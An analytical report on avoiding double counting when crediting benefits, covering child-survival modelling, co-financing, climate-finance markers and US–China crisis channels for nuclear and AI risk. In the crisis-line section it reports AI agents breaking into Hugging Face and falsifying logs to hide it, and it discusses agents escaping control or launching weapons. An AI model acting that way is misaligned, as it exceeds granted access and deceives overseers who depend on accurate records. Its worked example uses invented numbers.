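The Lives Saved Tool (LiST) is a computer model that health planners use to estimate how many mothers and young children a set of programmes will save. According to *The role of modeling in evaluation of maternal and child health programs*, it grew out of a spreadsheet of 23 interventions that researchers built in 2003. They estimated that high coverage of those interventions in the 42 countries with 90% of the world's child deaths could cut child mortality by more than 60%. According to the *Overview of the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)*, the model later grew to about 70 interventions. Winfrey, McKinnon and Stover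 (2011), in *Methods used in the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)*, explain that the model estimates deaths from each cause separately for five age groups of children under five.

For a single intervention, the model multiplies effectiveness by coverage. In an example from *Reducing diarrhoea deaths in South Africa*, an intervention that is 30% effective averts 30% of the deaths from a particular cause if everyone receives it. When there are several interventions, the model applies each one only to the deaths that remain. It applies prevention before treatment, which eliminates the potential for double counting, according to *Estimating the child health equity potential of improved sanitation in Nepal*.

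Suppose 1,000 children would die of diarrhoea in a year and none of them currently gets a vaccine or treatment. A vaccine that is 30% effective reaches half the children, so it prevents 15% of the deaths, or 150. A treatment that is 80% effective reaches 40% of the sick, so it prevents 32% of the remaining 850 deaths, or 272. Together they prevent 422 deaths, whereas calculating each against the original 1,000 deaths would give 470.

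Taking the treatment first would give the same total but credit 320 prevented deaths to treatment and 102 to the vaccine. The model's order makes sense medically, since a child who never falls ill doesn't need treatment. For dividing credit, though, the order is a convention, and it favours whoever pays for prevention. This matters when researchers use the model for one funder's accounts, as in *A method for estimating maternal and newborn lives saved from health-related investments*, which covers spending by the British government's aid department, because other donors and the local government may be paying for care that would save some of the same lives.

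LiST removes overlap only among the programmes it models. A separate report on a road project could count some of the same children as saved because they reached hospital faster, and LiST couldn't correct for that. The model also produces a single estimate for each set of inputs, with no range. The Nepal study left out the uncertainty in both its inputs and its results. An estimate of 422 deaths could therefore be far from the truth even without double counting, if the vaccine works less well in that country than it did in the trials.

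### Sharing the cost of one programme

A programme that keeps girls in school may also protect them from HIV. The health ministry can count the infections prevented and the education ministry can count the extra schooling without double counting. But if each ministry compares the whole cost with only its own benefit, both may reject a programme that is worth having.

To make the missing benefits visible, the Second Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine, a group of US experts, recommended in 2016 that analysts report results from the viewpoints of both the health sector and society as a whole. It also asked them to include an "impact inventory", a checklist of a programme's possible effects. The checklist covers health and medical costs, patients' time, unpaid care and transport, as well as effects on work, crime, education, housing and the environment. Analysts mark which effects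 they included from each viewpoint.

An inventory doesn't show who should pay, but it makes it harder to mistake an unstudied effect for an effect of zero. That mistake is easy to make with the mercury benefits that EPA left unpriced.

Remme, Vassall, Lutz and colleagues (2014) took up that question in *Financing structural interventions*. They compared three ways of deciding whether to fund a programme that gives cash to adolescent girls in Malawi. The ministries could carry out a joint benefit-cost analysis, each could decide alone whether the programme was good value for its own aims, or they could co-finance it. Under co-financing, each ministry works out the most it would pay for its own benefits, on condition that others cover the rest. They found that the programme was worth funding when all its benefits counted, but that ministries deciding alone could turn it down. Co-financing could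 get it funded without anyone having to put a dollar value on every outcome.

#### The Zomba trial

The programme came from a trial in Zomba, a district in southern Malawi, which Baird, Garfein, McIntosh and colleagues (2012) reported in the *Lancet*. They enrolled never-married girls and young women aged 13 to 22 in 176 areas. In a randomly chosen half of the areas, each family received $4 to $10 a month and the young woman herself received another $1 to $5. Some of the young women had to attend school regularly to get the money, while others got it without conditions.

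After 18 months, the researchers tested for HIV. Among those who had been in school at the start, 1.2% of the group offered cash had HIV, compared with 3.0% of the group not offered it. The trial found no significant difference among those who had already left school.

A rough calculation shows why an HIV programme might hesitate. The middle of the two payment ranges is about $10 a month, so 18 months of payments would cost at most about $180 per person, or $180,000 for 1,000 schoolgirls, before administration. If the cash accounts for the entire difference of 1.8 percentage points, the programme prevents 18 infections, at $10,000 each.

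Suppose the HIV funder normally pays up to $3,000 to prevent an infection. It would pay up to $54,000 to prevent those 18 infections, so it would reject the programme if it had to pay the full $180,000. Suppose also that the education ministry would pay up to $80,000 for the extra schooling and the welfare ministry up to $60,000 for the reduction in poverty. Neither ministry would fund the programme alone, but the three together would pay up to $194,000, which is more than it costs.

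The ministries' shares have to add up to the full cost. If the HIV budget pays $50,000, it can fairly report spending about $2,800 per infection prevented, as long as the other $130,000 appears in someone else's accounts. If every ministry reports a small share and nobody reports the remainder, the programme will look cheaper than it is in every ministry's accounts.

### Objections to co-financing

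The example depends heavily on the HIV result, for which the evidence is thin. The difference in Zomba came from 24 infections, 7 in the group offered cash and 17 in the other. The researchers didn't test for HIV at the start, so some infections may predate the programme. At the low end of their statistical range, the programme would prevent only about 3 infections per 1,000 schoolgirls. The contribution from the HIV budget would then fall from $54,000 to about $8,000, and the three ministries together would no longer cover the cost.

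Other studies give further reason for doubt. *Cash transfers for HIV prevention* describes a review of ten completed studies. Most measured behaviour such as reported condom use, and only a few tested for infections. A later trial in South Africa (Pettifor et al., 2016) found that cash conditional on school attendance didn't reduce new HIV infections. Nearly all the young women in that trial stayed in school whether or not they were offered money, so the payments could do little to increase schooling.

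*Spillover HIV prevention effects of a cash transfer trial in East Zimbabwe* (Schaefer, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) points out that most evidence that cash transfers help prevent HIV comes from trials designed for that purpose, often among young women. It is less clear whether ordinary cash programmes have the same effect, and they might even do harm. An HIV budget that helps fund a general welfare programme because of the Zomba results could therefore be paying for a co-benefit that the programme doesn't produce.

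Many budgets also can't be pooled. A donor may have restricted its money to HIV services, or the law may stop a health ministry from paying for schooling. Ministries approve their budgets at different times, and if one withdraws halfway through, the others have to cover its share or end the programme. Splitting the work can sometimes get around this, for example if the education ministry pays the cash and the HIV programme pays for testing. Otherwise, the finance ministry could fund the whole programme.

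Each ministry also gains by understating what it would pay. If the education ministry values the schooling at $180,000 and would fund the whole programme itself, a contribution from the HIV budget prevents no infections, and the money could have done more good elsewhere. Co-financing increases the total benefit only when the programme wouldn't go ahead, or would be smaller, without the extra money.

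### Marking aid for several environmental goals

Climate finance has a related problem, because one aid project can count towards several international promises. Restoring a mangrove forest, for example, may store carbon, protect a coastal town from storms and preserve wildlife. Officials call reducing greenhouse gases "mitigation" and preparing for the effects of climate change "adaptation".

Governments report their aid projects to the OECD and score them on four "Rio markers" for mitigation, adaptation, biodiversity and desertification, named after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The current rules are in the OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for officials. A project scores 2 on a marker if the goal was "principal", so the donor wouldn't have funded the project without it. It scores 1 if the goal was "significant", so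 the donor had other main reasons but designed or adjusted the project partly to serve it. It scores 0 if somebody checked and found that the project didn't target the goal. Officials leave the field empty if nobody checked.

The scores depend on a project's stated purpose, not its results. In one of the handbook's examples, a project that helps a health system cope with diseases spreading because of climate change can have the adaptation marker. A project that improves treatment of the same diseases without mentioning climate change can't, though it might save as many people. According to the handbook, positive side effects alone don't justify a second marker, whereas a benefit-cost analysis would count them.

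The OECD's data record a marked project at its full value, even if the goal is a small part of it. A project with two markers is therefore in both totals in full. The handbook tells analysts to subtract the overlap:

climate aid = adaptation total + mitigation total − projects marked for both

If a donor spends $60 million on adaptation alone, $40 million on mitigation alone and $100 million on projects marked for both, its adaptation total is $160 million and its mitigation total is $140 million. Adding them gives $300 million, but the donor spent only $200 million. With three or more markers, it is safer to count each project once from the project list.

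A project can have two principal goals if the donor would not have undertaken it without both. Similarly, the lung cancer deaths caused jointly by smoking and asbestos would not have occurred without both exposures. Because each goal was necessary for the whole project, the whole project can be attributed to each, but adding the two attributions would count the project twice.

#### Discounting the partly relevant projects

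Most donors reduce these figures before they report their climate finance to the United Nations. Thirty donors described their methods in the OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024), which covers finance from 2021 and 2022. Twenty-six started from the Rio markers and adjusted them, and 20 of those mainly used fixed percentages. Nearly all of them counted projects with a principal climate goal at 100%, apart from Switzerland, which used 85%. For projects with only a significant climate goal, most used between 30% and 50%, but Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia counted the full amount.

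The same $10 million project can therefore produce very different claims.

| Donor | One significant climate goal | Both climate goals significant |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | $3 million | $3 million |
| Japan | $5 million | $5 million |
| Germany | $5 million | $10 million |
| Poland | $10 million | $10 million |

Germany's method gives the same result as adding two halves, which is right if one half of the project serves adaptation and the other serves mitigation. If the same half serves both, as it might with a mangrove forest, Japan's result is better.

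Donors that assess projects individually tend to find smaller shares. France's development agency most often counted 22% of the money for a project with a significant adaptation goal and 23% for mitigation. When the Netherlands reviewed a few large programmes with significant goals, it counted between 1% and 27%, compared with its standard 40%. These figures aren't averages for all donors, and the French agency decides the percentage first and works out the score from it. But the figures suggest that a flat 40% or 50% could be well above the true share.

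Outside analysts have mostly adopted similar percentages because they have nothing better. Oxfam uses 30% for its low estimate and 50% for its high one. The anti-poverty campaign ONE uses 40%, and explains in *The Climate Finance Files Methodology* that this figure is common, that it is better than counting 100%, and that most donors don't publish a figure for each project. ONE also complains that the markers' designers meant them to identify projects, not to track money. The OECD partly agrees. In its handbook, it calls the markers descriptive rather than strictly quantitative, but says they allow an approximate estimate.

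### The development banks' method

Multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank, are owned by groups of governments and lend mainly for development. Ten of them use a joint method intended to count only the relevant part of each project as climate finance. The European Investment Bank's *2023 Joint Report on Multilateral Development Banks’ Climate Finance* (2024) describes the method in detail.

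To count money as adaptation finance, a bank has to describe the climate risk in a particular place, state that it intends to reduce that risk, and show how specific activities will do so. It then counts the money for those activities, not the value of everything they protect. In one broadband expansion project, $9.71 million, or 6.47%, counted as adaptation finance, for work such as protecting the network from natural disasters. In a different project, the whole loan of about €130 million counted because its purpose was to build a breakwater against coastal erosion.

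For mitigation, the banks use a list of eligible activities. They count all the finance for a typical wind farm, but only the part spent on efficient equipment in a larger factory investment. A list works for mitigation because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, whereas an adaptation project such as a sea wall is useful only in certain places. The banks leave out some activities that lower emissions now but could lock in polluting technology for decades. Eligibility depends on the type of activity rather than the bank's reason for funding it, so a project could qualify without having a Rio marker.

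Five of the banks separately reported $3.26 billion for projects with both benefits in 2023, about 2.6% of the ten banks' climate finance. In the main tables, the banks put this money under either mitigation or adaptation, so the two totals can be added without double counting, unlike the Rio marker totals. The European Investment Bank's *2025 Joint Summary Report on Multilateral Development Banks’ Climate Finance* (2026) lists about $120.9 billion for mitigation and $41.7 billion for adaptation, which together make up the overall total of $162.5 billion. But readers can't tell from those totals how much money served both goals.

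Adding figures across institutions takes more care because more than one institution may report the same money. In 2023 the Asian Development Bank managed $13 million of adaptation finance that belonged to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Both reported it, so the joint total counted it only once. The multilateral development banks together also managed $4.1 billion of outside money in low- and middle-income countries, which they list separately because donor governments may already have reported some of it. According to the *2017 Joint Report on MDBs’ Climate Finance*, two banks that fund the same project can also both report the same money invested by others alongside them, so the gross figures need correcting before they are added.

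### Funding claimed and harm prevented

All this work ensures that each dollar is counted only once, but it doesn't measure what the dollar achieved. The European Investment Bank notes that building something outside a flood zone may cost nothing extra, and the banks' adaptation figures can't capture a measure that has no cost. The choice of site could therefore prevent more damage than an expensive flood wall and still add nothing to adaptation finance. The breakwater loan, however, counts in full once the bank commits the money, even if the breakwater later fails.

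One of the banks lent €65 million to a company that makes undersea cables for offshore wind farms and islands, and counted all of it as mitigation. It expected the loan to cut emissions by 270 tonnes a year and to help connect 800 to 1,500 megawatts of new renewable power each year. The 270 tonnes presumably come from the factory, since that much wind power would save far more. But whoever finances the wind farms can claim those larger savings too. Both lenders can report their loans in full because the money is separate, but some of the emissions the two loans prevent are the same.

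Splitting a benefit in proportion to funding makes the credits add up to the total, but it doesn't measure each funder's effect. Suppose two donors each give $5 million for a $10 million flood wall that will save 40 lives, and each is credited with 20. If the wall can't be built for less and nobody else would pay, withdrawing either donation would mean that none of the 40 lives are saved. If another donor was ready to replace the missing money, all 40 would still be saved. Two foundations that jointly fund a crisis channel could likewise agree on how much each paid and still not know what either contribution had changed.

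## Interventions said to reduce both nuclear and AI risk

Estimating the effect of a contribution to a crisis channel requires knowing how the channel is supposed to prevent a catastrophe. Funders tend to describe this broadly. Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2022) calls international stability "a pathway that we believe shapes a number of the biggest risks", including nuclear war and AI. One project Founders Pledge had in mind was an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which it hoped would make military AI less destabilising in the near term and provide a basis for later efforts to govern AI.

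Crisis hotlines, promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and talks between the United States and China can all be presented as reducing both risks. Each might prevent a nuclear catastrophe that doesn't involve AI, an AI catastrophe that doesn't involve nuclear weapons, or one that involves both. The table gives the most plausible route in each case.

| Measure | Nuclear risk alone | AI risk alone | Shared pathway |
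|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | Leaders explain an accident, or agree to limit or end a war | One government warns the other about an AI system that has escaped control | A government explains that an AI system's intrusion was not a deliberate attack |
| Human control of launch | Rules out automatic launch by ordinary, non-AI equipment | Little direct effect | Stops an AI system from launching weapons by itself |
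| US–China dialogue | Fewer dangerous encounters between the two militaries | Better testing of AI models before release | Agreement on what counts as an AI incident and whom to call |

### Crisis lines

Founders Pledge's investigation of hotlines lists three uses for them: calming a crisis before it becomes a war, keeping a war limited, and ending one. Almost all of the historical record is about the first use.

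The Six-Day War of 1967 is the best-documented case because all its hotline messages are now public. Founders Pledge classified about 86% of them as attempts to manage the crisis, about 5% as threats, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Leaders therefore used the line as intended in at least one crisis, though the count doesn't show whether the messages changed what either side did.

The closest the hotline came to averting a disaster was on 28 December 1984, when the Soviet Union reportedly used it to warn Washington about a missile launched by mistake. The missile appeared to be heading for Hamburg but crashed in Finland. Such a warning could plausibly stop a government from retaliating, but Founders Pledge found little historical evidence about the episode.

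In other crises, hotlines went unused or unanswered. In 1983 Soviet officials misread a NATO exercise, Able Archer, as possible preparation for an attack, and neither side is known to have used the hotline to clear it up. In 2001 an American spy plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan after a Chinese fighter flew too close to it. American officials tried repeatedly to reach China's leaders by hotline and got no response. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Joe Biden's White House, later said that hotlines to China had "just rung, kind of endlessly in empty rooms". In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Pakistan prepared to strike back, and the two countries reportedly did not use their hotline.

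These cases are good evidence that a hotline can exist and still fail to carry a message when it matters. They are weaker evidence that hotlines are useless, since a few successful calls could justify having them despite many failures. The successes are also hard to interpret, because governments often set up hotlines when relations are improving, and the better relations, rather than the hotline, may settle the next crisis. Founders Pledge is unsure whether hotlines raise or lower the risk of escalation.

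Hotlines could save the most lives by helping to limit or end a nuclear war, since an all-out war would kill far more people than a limited one, but they are untested in this role. Founders Pledge warns that existing lines may not survive a nuclear war, because their terminals are near likely targets and the equipment may be vulnerable to cyberattack or the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The technical details are secret, so the lines could be sturdier than outsiders think. Because the most important pairs of rivals already have hotlines, Founders Pledge considers new ones a low priority for donors and would rather find out why China doesn't answer.

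The AI channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would do little to reduce nuclear risk alone, because the older lines already cover ordinary military crises. Its benefits would have to fall in the other two columns of the table.

To reduce AI risk alone, the channel would need several other steps to work as well. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. He said both governments would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. The government receiving the warning would still have to reach someone who could block the agent in time.

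Any of these steps could fail, starting with the company's own discovery of the problem. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Experts also expect the channel to handle incidents much smaller than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Handling small incidents might prepare the two governments for a large one, or stop a small one from growing, but the channel has no record yet to support either idea.

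The case for the shared pathway is somewhat better. Suppose AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. A call could give an innocent explanation before the other side put its forces on alert.

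But a government that had ordered the attack would offer the same explanation. To be believed, the caller would probably have to share the agent's activity records or help shut it down. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff. They would be better able to do this than two leaders on a phone call.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no inspection system. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in a 2022 paper for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control.

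Donald Trump and Xi discussed a similar issue in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement he described covers more than the 2024 statement, because major military actions include conventional ones. It could also be weaker, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

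China's account is less specific. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a phrase that doesn't mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human participation is enough.

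Almost all of the benefit of such a promise is on the shared pathway. If both countries keep it, no AI system will start a nuclear war by launching weapons on its own. The promise does very little about nuclear risk that doesn't involve AI, because a leader could deliberately order a nuclear strike without breaking it. It also does nothing directly about an AI system that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. Supporters could argue that agreeing on one limit makes it easier to agree on others, much as Founders Pledge hopes that an incidents agreement will help with later AI governance, but this is conjecture.

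Even on the shared pathway, the promise covers only the final decision. If an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and an officer believes the report and launches, the AI will have caused the launch even though a human controlled it. Founders Pledge illustrates how close the world has come to nuclear war with the story of a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with the outside world during the Cuban missile crisis. US ships were dropping depth charges to force it to surface, and its captain, who believed that war had begun, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer whose approval he needed, refused. The story supports keeping humans in control, but it was also a human who wanted to fire. It helped that a second person had the authority to refuse, and a general promise of human control doesn't guarantee that.

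The benefit also depends on the baseline. If neither country intended to let AI launch nuclear weapons, their promise not to do so has no additional effect today, just as a new pollution limit has none when companies already meet it. The promise could matter later if a government came under pressure to respond faster than people can deliberate. It might then make automation more embarrassing to propose, or reassure a rival that it doesn't need to automate first. These effects are plausible but have not been observed.

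### Official and unofficial talks

Talks between governments act earlier and less directly than a crisis line. China's commerce ministry says China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as well as the separate incident channel. The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The White House did not specify in its announcement when the incident channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's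 *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report.

Both governments said the next exchange would take place by the end of November 2026. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November, and on 24 November a Chinese opinion article, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as forthcoming. It is unclear whether it went ahead. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent, before travelling to Shenzhen, said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. The presidents discussed AI at their meeting, but that seems to have been separate from the round planned for the 27th.

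For AI risk alone, the most concrete proposal is to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release. If one country's test revealed a dangerous capability that the other's had missed, a developer could fix or withhold the model. Bessent has also suggested discussing how to respond to uncontrollable agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from spreading to groups outside government, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. There is no public evidence yet that the talks have led a developer to change a model.

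The talks are supposed to act on the shared pathway by making the incident channel usable. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 says the governments first need to agree on what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side doesn't report. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Without an answer, officials could lose hours deciding whether to call.

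Military talks address only nuclear risk, but they do so more directly. The two defence departments met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, and officers met in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea and in the air (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). Preventing a collision in the South China Sea could prevent the first step towards a war. But these meetings would have happened without the AI dialogue, so they belong in its baseline. Some nuclear benefit could be credited to the AI dialogue if it improved relations enough to make the military talks work better, but this would be very hard to demonstrate.

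The military talks also show how easily dialogue can stop. Meetings under the 1998 maritime safety agreement stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and didn't resume until April 2024 (UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*). The two countries therefore had no regular safety meetings for about 20 months, when relations were especially tense. The AI dialogue began within trade negotiations, so a tariff dispute could interrupt it too.

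Unofficial talks may survive such a break. "Track II" dialogues bring together people outside government, such as academics and retired officers, while "Track 1.5" dialogues also include serving officials in a private capacity. Participants can explain what a hostile public statement meant, or test an idea that neither government is ready to propose. Founders Pledge recommends both kinds and says some empirical evidence supports them. It also suggests a dialogue on hotlines, to learn whether Chinese leaders see a crisis call as a way to reduce risk or as a source of advantage.

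The effect of unofficial talks is hard to isolate, because it almost always depends on what a government does afterwards. If academics at a meeting propose a rule for reporting AI incidents and diplomats later adopt it, both groups can reasonably say the rule wouldn't exist without them.

### What these measures could make worse

Several co-costs are possible, and there is much more evidence for some than for others. A government might take fewer precautions because it has a hotline or a promise, even if neither would work in a crisis. It is well documented that Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered, but whether anyone took fewer precautions because they expected an answer is conjecture. The Shenzhen agreement carries a similar risk, because governments have no known way to check a rival's promise.

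A reliable line could also encourage leaders to take more risks. A leader who expects to be able to explain a limited attack may be more willing to order one. Founders Pledge suggests that doubt about whether communications will survive might deter escalation. It proposes testing this in wargames by randomly giving some teams a working channel and taking it away from others. It knew of no such experiment, so there is little basis for estimating the size of this effect or judging whether it outweighs the benefit of being able to talk.

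Disclosure of weaknesses is a more immediate concern for an AI channel. A government that reports an AI agent inside its power grid tells a rival that the grid can be breached. The records that would make the report believable might also reveal how the intrusion worked, or how an American company's model behaves. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. No known leak has come from the channel, but governments have an incentive to say too little, which could make it useless in the most serious cases. This conflict is sharper for nuclear risk, because the incident most worth reporting would be an AI system reaching nuclear command and control, where a government would least want to admit a weakness.

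Leaders can also use a hotline to make threats, as they did in 1967, and could use one to lie. Founders Pledge argues that even a threat can be useful if it tells an opponent which actions would provoke a response. This co-cost is real in that leaders have sent threats, but nobody has shown that those threats made the crisis worse.

Finally, hotlines might draw officials' and donors' attention away from better interventions. In 1967 solar flares disabled American early-warning radars, and the US Air Force prepared its nuclear bombers for take-off in case the Soviet Union had jammed the radars before an attack. A forecasting centre identified the real cause in time. A country could improve its own warning systems in this way without a rival's cooperation. This example doesn't show that anyone has neglected warning systems because of hotlines, but analysts could compare the benefits of the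 two.

If the cost of a dialogue already includes officials' time, valued at what they would otherwise have achieved, listing neglected work as a co-cost would count the same loss twice. Neglected work is a separate co-cost only if the dialogue causes further neglect, for example because legislators decide the problem has been dealt with and cancel another programme.

### The case for assessing risks together

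The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011. It argues that policy often deals with one catastrophic risk at a time and so misses measures that would reduce several at once (GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*). Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, propose putting all the risks and all the options for reducing them into a single analysis. Their measure of an action's expected cost-effectiveness is:

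expected cost-effectiveness = (P₀ − P₁) × X ÷ C

P₀ is the baseline probability of a global catastrophe, P₁ is the probability with the action, X is the severity of the catastrophe and C is the cost. If X is the same for every action, it cancels out in comparisons, so analysts can choose between actions without putting a value on the catastrophe.

The formula suits interventions that target both risks because it uses the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. It counts a nuclear war caused by an AI failure only once, and nobody has to decide whether to credit the nuclear or the AI budget for preventing it. The formula also accounts for co-costs, since an action that makes some catastrophe more likely raises P₁.

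Its weakness, which Baum and Barrett acknowledge, is that it treats all catastrophes as equally severe. A nuclear war that leaves survivors who can rebuild would be a smaller loss than an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. An account that assigns both the same severity could therefore favour the wrong intervention, even if all its probabilities were right.

Baum and Barrett's best example of a measure that works across many risks is making society more resilient. Spare capacity in supply chains and local food stocks could help survivors of a nuclear war, an asteroid collision or a volcanic eruption. Resilience would help much less against an AI system that could kill everyone however well they prepared. Most of the other overlaps they describe are between risks of the same type. They class nuclear war as large-scale violence, which arms control and better international relations can reduce,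 and AI as a technology disaster, which calls for safer designs and better governance. A crisis line that reduces both risks would have to work across those categories, so their examples of overlap within a category aren't evidence that it does.

Baum and Barrett also argue that when one action reduces two risks, it matters less which risk is larger. This is true if one option reduces both risks at least as much as another and costs no more, because it is then the better choice whatever the sizes of the risks. The sizes do matter when choosing between a crisis line that does more to reduce nuclear risk and a model-testing programme that does more to reduce AI risk. They also matter when an action reduces one risk and increases another, and Baum and Barrett say judgements about such trade-offs are highly sensitive to how analysts quantify the risks. Their example is a decision to launch a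 superintelligent AI, which might help to prevent other catastrophes or might cause one itself. The possible co-costs of crisis lines create a smaller version of the same problem.

Baum and Barrett mostly offer a structure for the calculation. For AI, they describe a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that would all have to hold before a superintelligent system caused a catastrophe. The system would have to be possible to build, someone would have to build it, attempts to contain it would have to fail, its goals would have to be harmful, and it would have to go undeterred. The tree makes it easier to see which step a proposed safeguard is meant to affect. Baum and Barrett say that analysts could put numbers on the steps, though these would often be uncertain, and their description of the tree includes none. They also don't estimate how much a US–China crisis line would change either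 risk, so a foundation that adopted their formula would have to find its own values for P₀ and P₁.

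## A worked account of a crisis channel

Every probability and dollar amount in this example is invented, because nobody has reliable values of P₀ and P₁ for a crisis channel. The numbers illustrate how the accounting works and are not evidence that any real channel is worth funding. The accounting rules come from air pollution, public health and foreign aid. Extending them to a crisis channel is this report's own analogy, and neither EPA nor the other sources propose it.

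In this hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed governments already have an ordinary hotline. Two foundations, one working on nuclear weapons and the other on AI, are deciding whether to pay for a new channel. Its technical staff could report an AI incident to the other side and explain it.

### Counting each catastrophe once

Over the next ten years, a nuclear catastrophe has a probability of 2% and an AI catastrophe 5%. A nuclear war started by an AI failure counts as both, and has a probability of 0.5%. That leaves 1.5% for other nuclear catastrophes and 4.5% for other AI catastrophes. If at most one of these events can happen in the decade, the probability of any catastrophe is 6.5%. Adding the 2% and the 5% would give 7%, because it counts the shared 0.5% twice.

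The channel halves the risk on the shared pathway, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. It cuts the other nuclear risk by a tenth, or 0.15 points, and the other AI risk by a fiftieth, or 0.09 points. All three reductions count, whichever risk a foundation considers its target.

The nuclear foundation reports a reduction of 0.40 points (0.15 + 0.25), and the AI foundation reports 0.34 (0.09 + 0.25). Each figure is correct for its own risk, but adding them gives 0.74, which counts the 0.25 from the shared pathway twice. Subtracting that overlap once gives the true total of 0.49. The same correction applies to aid projects with two Rio markers.

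Assuming that only one catastrophe can happen makes little difference. If the three routes were independent, so that more than one could occur in the same decade, the total would be about 0.47 instead of 0.49. Counting the shared pathway twice is an error roughly ten times as large.

The channel might also have benefits that these numbers leave out. It could prevent a war too small to count as a catastrophe, or an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The account should list these benefits on separate lines, because a hospital shutdown and the death of a tenth of humanity can't be measured in the same unit. EPA (2024), in the third edition of its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, tells analysts to list any effect they couldn't quantify, explain why, and describe what is known about its size.

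Under the guidelines, analysts also decide whose gains and losses count, and must count the same people for benefits and costs. An account that includes lives saved in both countries should therefore include what both governments spend on staff, even if the foundations never see the second government's bill.

### Taking out what would have happened anyway

The two governments already have a hotline, but the first estimate compared the new channel with having no line. The hotline would have provided 0.10 points of the 0.15-point reduction in other nuclear risk without the new channel. Only the remaining 0.05 points are due to the new channel, so its total reduction falls from 0.49 to 0.39 points. Counting the hotline also lowers the probability of any catastrophe without the new channel from 6.5% to 6.4%.

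The 0.10 is open to dispute. *Call me maybe*, the Founders Pledge investigation of hotlines, suggests that ordinary phones have made hotlines less necessary than in the Cold War. Donald Trump, for example, gave Kim Jong Un a direct number to call. But Washington and Moscow sometimes used their hotline when faster channels were available, possibly because a hotline message conveys urgency. Any benefit an analyst attributes to ordinary phones or the old hotline has to be subtracted from the new channel's share.

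EPA says analysts must justify any baseline assumption that people will comply with an existing international agreement. This seems right for hotlines, because Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered. The 0.10 should therefore reflect how often the other side is likely to answer rather than what the two governments promised.

The official US–China channel for AI incidents raises a similar problem because it was still a plan in November 2026, according to EconoTimes. EPA keeps proposed rules out of its main baseline, and includes an imminent rule only if its requirements and effects are highly certain. By that standard, someone assessing a privately funded US–China channel should leave the official one out of the main estimate and publish a second estimate that includes it. The nuclear and AI gains must come from the same estimate, because mixing them would assume that the official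 channel both exists and doesn't.

The same baseline applies to costs. Suppose running the new channel requires $40 million of staff and equipment over ten years, but $8 million of that is for translators and secure lines already funded for the old hotline. EPA's guidelines put spending that an earlier rule has already caused into the baseline, so only the other $32 million counts as a cost of the new channel.

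### The harm a channel could do

A channel could also start a war. One government might report that an AI agent has escaped into the other's power grid, and the other might take the report as cover for a deliberate attack and put its nuclear forces on alert. Suppose this adds 0.05 points to the risk. Because such a war would begin with an AI failure, the co-cost counts against the shared pathway, reducing the gain there from 0.25 to 0.20 and the channel's total to 0.34.

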